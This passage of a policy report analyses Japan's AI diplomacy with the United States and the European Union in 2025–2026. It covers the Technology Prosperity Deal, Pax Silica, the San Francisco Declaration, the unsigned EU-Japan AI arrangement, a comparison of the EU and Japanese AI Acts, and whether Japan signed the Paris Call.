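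The 2025 deal can be read as Washington demoting safety and Japan going along with it, and the wording gives this reading considerable support. In the AI section, the word "safety" appears only in the name of Japan's institute. The governments justified the partnership as a way to promote innovation and adoption, and they dropped a process that their leaders had endorsed 18 months earlier. The American summary of the two leaders' meeting in March 2026 did not mention AI testing, though it did mention national parks.

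Another plausible interpretation is that the same technical work continued under a name that the Trump administration could accept. Measurement and standards were central to the US institute from the start because it belonged to a measurement agency, and understanding an advanced model better requires testing it. The 2025 text is also more specific than the 2024 sentence, which assigned the institutes no particular tasks. Its aim of interoperability between guidelines gives the crosswalks a clearer mandate. Two months after the 2025 agreement, the International Network also dropped "safety" from its name.

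The institutes' later activity does not fully support either view. The United States did not abandon the partnership, since contact continued. The Japan AI Safety Institute listed the United States among the partners with which it exchanged views in the year to March 2026, and Japan's second AI Basic Plan, of July 2026, mentions exchanges with CAISI on evaluation and standards. But the institute would have had results to report if substantial technical work had continued, and its report lists no bilateral project with CAISI and does not mention the Technology Prosperity Deal. The report's section on international cooperation instead records the institute's memorandum with Anthropic, signed one day after the deal.

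Japan AISI worked with a private US research company to study how American businesses, mainly in finance, combine AI governance with cybersecurity, and passed the results to Japanese ministries. It also noted that its American and British counterparts were working with developers to evaluate models, and wrote that Japan needed to explore similar cooperation.

The partnership's political purpose probably changed a great deal and its joint work only a little, because there was little joint work to change. The crosswalks came early, and most joint testing took place in the International Network. However, the report covers only the first five months of the deal, and Donovan's warning about slow results also applies here. A joint measurement standard or a new crosswalk would be good evidence that the partnership is still productive.

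### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Since late 2025 the two governments have put more diplomatic effort into AI supply chains than into AI safety. They work mainly through Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the minerals, chips, energy and factories AI depends on. Japan was one of seven countries that signed the group's founding declaration in December 2025, and the declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to the think tank ITIF (2026).

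This work has brought Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MOFA) back into the relationship, building on the recent science and technology memorandum that the Cabinet Office signed. Takeshi Akahori, a senior deputy foreign minister, represented Japan at the founding summit in Washington on 12 December (MOFA, *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the “Pax Silica Summit”*, 2025). In the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit*, also published by MOFA, the two governments described economic cooperation as an indispensable part of their alliance and credited the memorandum, along with others on critical minerals and shipbuilding, with adding momentum.

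At the second Pax Silica summit in June 2026, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories committed to growth-friendly policies over strict rules for AI. Japan was probably among them, since Akahori attended and the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs also counted 35 participating countries and regions in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026). The commitment would require little change from Japan, because its own AI law is mainly promotional.

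The latest text is the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, signed on 15 November 2026 by Japan, the United States, Britain, Australia, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The EU had joined Pax Silica by June but did not sign. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists its participation in the "Founders Retreat", where the signing took place, on its news page, *What's New*.

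The declaration aims to protect the technology and infrastructure behind advanced AI. The risks it covers include economic coercion, supply disruptions and unauthorised technology transfers, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026). The declaration does not name China, but Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) describes it as written with China in mind and as a message to Beijing before that week's meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping.

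The ten governments proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. Judging by their titles, none focuses on testing AI models for safety, although the last could cover model security. The groups extend several aims of the Technology Prosperity Deal, especially adoption and technology protection, from two countries to ten.

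How the groups will work and what funding will be available are still open questions. In March 2026 the US State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times could not determine from public records how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

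## The European Union: the Digital Partnership and the planned AI safety arrangement

Japan's AI cooperation with the European Union runs mainly through a ministerial council that meets once a year. In May 2025 the council promised a separate document on AI, probably between the EU AI Office and Japan AISI. A year later the two sides had expanded its scope to include research but had not signed it, and neither appears to have announced a signing since. The EU is the only one of Japan's three partners with a general law that binds AI developers, so its rules differ more from Japan's than those of Britain or the United States do.

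### The Digital Partnership and who runs it

Japan and the EU launched their Digital Partnership at a summit in Tokyo in May 2022. The Digital Partnership is non-binding, but the wider relationship rests on two treaties, the Strategic Partnership Agreement and the Economic Partnership Agreement. The EU and Japan's *Joint statement following the EU-Japan Summit 2025* (2025) calls these treaties the "legal foundations" of the EU-Japan partnership. A protocol to the economic agreement has bound both sides on cross-border data flows since July 2024, but they have made only political commitments to each other on AI.

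The partnership's council first met in Tokyo in July 2023 and has since alternated between Brussels and Tokyo. The next meeting is due in Tokyo in 2027. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, chaired the May 2026 meeting for the EU. Japan's co-chairs were the minister for digital transformation, the minister for internal affairs and communications, and a parliamentary vice-minister from METI, according to the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting* (2026). The Japanese chairs in 2025 came from the same three portfolios.

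MOFA was not among the chairs in either year. It has more influence over the leaders' summits, whose statements it prepares. But at the July 2025 summit in Tokyo, the leaders mostly adopted the digital ministries' work on AI by welcoming the results of that year's council. In the statement's security chapter, they promised to cooperate on the responsible use of AI, alongside disarmament and arms control. This was the part closest to MOFA's own work, which includes talks on military AI.

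### What the statements promise on AI

The council promised to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" in both 2025 and 2026, but its more specific aims changed between the two years. The July 2025 summit's specific aims differed from both sets.

| Subject | Council, May 2025 | Summit, July 2025 | Council, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AI document | Work towards signing one | Not mentioned | Sign one, on research, innovation and safety |
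| Hiroshima AI Process | Advance its results and take them beyond the G7 | Encourage more companies to join | Encourage more governments and companies to support it, including in the Global South |
| AI rules | No specific aim | Compatible policies | Better understanding of each other's frameworks |
| International talks on AI | Exchange information | No specific aim | Exchange information and seek to align positions |

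Japan and the EU now cooperate on the Hiroshima AI Process mainly by seeking more supporters for it. The EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the third meeting* (2025) still aimed to develop the results of the Process further. By 2026 the stated task was to find more supporters, without adding anything new to the Process itself.

The 2026 council added exchanges on the use of AI in public administration and welcomed cooperation on AI summits, including the one Japan hopes to host. It was more cautious about rules than the leaders, who ten months earlier had wanted their digital policies to become compatible in areas that included AI. The ministers noted that both sides' AI laws were now taking effect and wanted to understand them better.

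The ministers went further on other digital subjects at the same meeting. They were working towards possible mutual recognition of security schemes for internet-connected devices, under which each side would accept the other's checks. The two sides had also tested whether digital student records issued on one side could be verified on the other, and were discussing mutual recognition of electronic signatures. They set no goal of mutual recognition for AI. One likely reason is that mutual recognition needs comparable requirements on both sides, and Japan has no equivalent of the EU's duties for AI developers.

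### The arrangement that remains unsigned

In May 2025 the EU and Japan were "working towards signing an Administrative Arrangement for further cooperation on AI", but they did not say which bodies would sign it or set a date. That September the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, said in Tokyo that the AI Office was exploring an administrative arrangement with Japan AISI (Sakamaki, 2025, *EU aims to strengthen cooperation with Japan on AI, digital regulations*). This was most likely the arrangement the council had meant in May.

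By May 2026 Japan and the EU were calling the planned AI safety arrangement a "Cooperation Arrangement" and wanted it to cover AI research and innovation as well as safety. They had still not named the parties to it. The wider scope could bring in more parties, because Japan AISI mainly works on evaluation and guidance and does not fund research.

The European Commission gave the document little prominence. Its *EU and Japan accelerate cooperation on AI, data, quantum and chips* (2026) mentions AI in the headline, but the opening summary lists benefits in data flows, digital identities, research, platform regulation and infrastructure.

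Other arrangements moved faster, and the two sides can evidently conclude this kind of document in a few months when they want to. In May 2025 the council was also still "working towards" an arrangement on competition in digital markets between Japan's Fair Trade Commission and two departments of the European Commission, and they had signed it by the July summit. A year later MIC and the Commission's digital department also had an arrangement on online platforms.

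In both of those cases, each party enforces a law. The AI Office also enforces one, but Japan AISI does not. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates Japan's work with foreign AI safety institutes, does not co-chair the council that promised the arrangement. These differences may have slowed progress on the arrangement, although neither side has publicly explained the delay.

The EU's arrangement with Singapore is the best available guide to what a Japanese one might contain. The Commission and Singapore's digital ministry signed it in November 2024 to start cooperation between the AI Office and Singapore's AI safety institute. According to EU Reporter's *EU and Singapore strengthen co-operation on AI safety*, it covers:

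- exchanges of information and good practice on the safety of general-purpose models;
- joint testing and evaluation;
- tools and benchmarks;
- technical standards;
- research on safe and trustworthy AI.

Singapore reached this point within two years of signing its Digital Partnership with the EU in 2023. Japan signed its partnership earlier but has not yet reached the same point.

Japan has probably lost little in practice so far without a bilateral arrangement, because Japan AISI and the AI Office already take part in the International Network's joint tests. An arrangement could let Japan and the EU choose their own tests, such as tests of how well a model's safeguards work in Japanese and smaller European languages. It would not by itself give Japan AISI access to the technical files that developers give the AI Office, because the EU AI Act protects those files as confidential.

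Joint research can also go ahead without the arrangement. Japan and the EU have agreed in principle that Japan will join Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. They have also finished talks on making it easier to send personal data from the EU to Japan for academic research. A joint project on 6G networks, which includes work on AI, has been running since April 2025.

### One model under two laws

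If a company in Osaka trains a large general-purpose language model and releases it in Japan and the EU in October 2026, the EU AI Act applies even though the company is Japanese, because it is placing the model on the EU market.

Before the release, the company must appoint a representative in the EU. It must write technical documentation that the AI Office can ask to see, and give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

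The company has further obligations if its model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold only very large training runs cross. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

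These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Japan's AI Act requires much less of the same company. The company must cooperate with the government's AI measures, but it has no file to prepare or threshold to check, and it faces no fines under the Act. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance and advice. It also issues guidelines, which under the Act should reflect international norms. Other Japanese laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, still apply.

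| Question for the company | EU AI Act | Japan's AI Act | Hiroshima code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must it document the model? | Yes, for the AI Office and for businesses that use the model | No | Asks for public reports on abilities and limits |
| Must it test for serious risks? | Yes, if the model poses systemic risk | No | Asks for testing before and after release |
| Must it report serious incidents? | Yes, if the model poses systemic risk | No, but it must cooperate with government measures | Asks for responsible sharing with other organisations |
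| What if it does nothing? | The Commission can fine it | The government can advise it | No penalty |

The Hiroshima code therefore adds the most in Japan, where it covers work that the law leaves to the company. In the EU, it adds a few items outside the core duties for general-purpose models, such as prioritizing safety research and AI that helps with global problems like climate change. If the company wants recognition for following the code, it can answer the OECD's questionnaire.

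### Does the Hiroshima code bridge the two systems?

There is a reasonable case that it does. The company in the example could test its model once, then use the results in its EU file, its internal Japanese guidelines and its OECD report. Both laws also allow for the code. The EU AI Act requires the AI Office to take account of international approaches when helping to draw up codes of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply. Japan's Act ties its national guidelines to international norms. Companies from both sides already answer the same questions for the OECD.

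The main objection is that following the code has no legal effect in Europe. The Commission does not accept an OECD report as proof of compliance, and the OECD does not check what companies report. A company that meets the EU's duties for systemic-risk models has already done much of what the code asks, but one that follows only the code may still lack a European representative, a summary of its training content and an adequate copyright policy.

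The difference could cause the Osaka company the most trouble over copyright. Japanese law lets developers train on copyrighted works without permission in most cases, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. EU law lets owners opt out of commercial text and data mining, and the AI Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting those opt-outs. The Act's preamble extends this requirement to models trained outside the EU. The Hiroshima code calls for developers to protect intellectual property but does not specify whether they should follow the Japanese or the EU rule. A company could therefore train lawfully in Japan and report honestly under the code without having prepared its data for the European market.

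The code is more useful as a common checklist than as a way to link Japanese and EU law. It can save a developer from repeating tests and explanations. To go further, the EU would have to recognise particular Japanese tests or documents, and the council's plan to improve mutual understanding does not go that far.

### The Paris Call and the aim of aligning positions

On 9 November 2026, six months after the council promised to seek common positions in international forums, President Emmanuel Macron hosted leaders and AI companies for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration on the most advanced models. The declaration was an early test of whether Japan and the EU would take a common position.

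Its signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating these models and managing their risks, publish non-sensitive evaluation results, and share warnings of serious incidents. Developers promised to keep the ability to shut down models under their control. The declaration credits the Hiroshima process with helping to lay the groundwork and gives the International Network a role in making tests comparable.

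Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who joined online, told the meeting that advanced AI posed new security challenges, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and that countries had to deal with them together, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). The declaration describes the risks similarly.

Published accounts conflict on whether Japan signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) named the same six countries. *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026) reported on 11 November that Takaichi had not signed.

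However, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, lists nine countries. The three additions are Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

Japan probably did sign, though this still needs confirmation from Tokyo. The Canadian government noted that the declaration was open to new endorsements and that its list was being updated, so the shorter list was provisional. The Dutch text is also closer to the host's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Both include "verification" among the areas that need quick results, while the Canadian text does not. However, the Dutch list oddly leaves out Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that Canada had listed. Jiji Press mentioned neither a signature nor a refusal, and the Japanese government does not seem to have given any reason for staying out.

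If Japan signed the declaration, it accepted some language that goes beyond its own law. Signatories committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. The EU already has such an authority for general-purpose models, the AI Office, but Japan does not, so the commitment would have little effect there unless the government strengthens Japan's AI Act. Stanciuc reported that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it lacks enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

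The Paris Call is only weak evidence that Japan and the EU are aligning their positions. Three EU members signed, but no EU institution is on either government's list. The format may explain this, since the lists have a heading for heads of state and government but none for international bodies. Japan also deals with EU members individually, and held AI dialogues with France in June 2026 and Germany in October. Agreement with either country does not show that Japan and the EU coordinated beforehand.

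The council gave the United Nations as an example of a forum, and a joint proposal on AI there would be a better test of cooperation between Japan and the EU. Outside the UN, they do not always sign the same agreements. Six days after the Paris meeting, Japan signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains without the EU.
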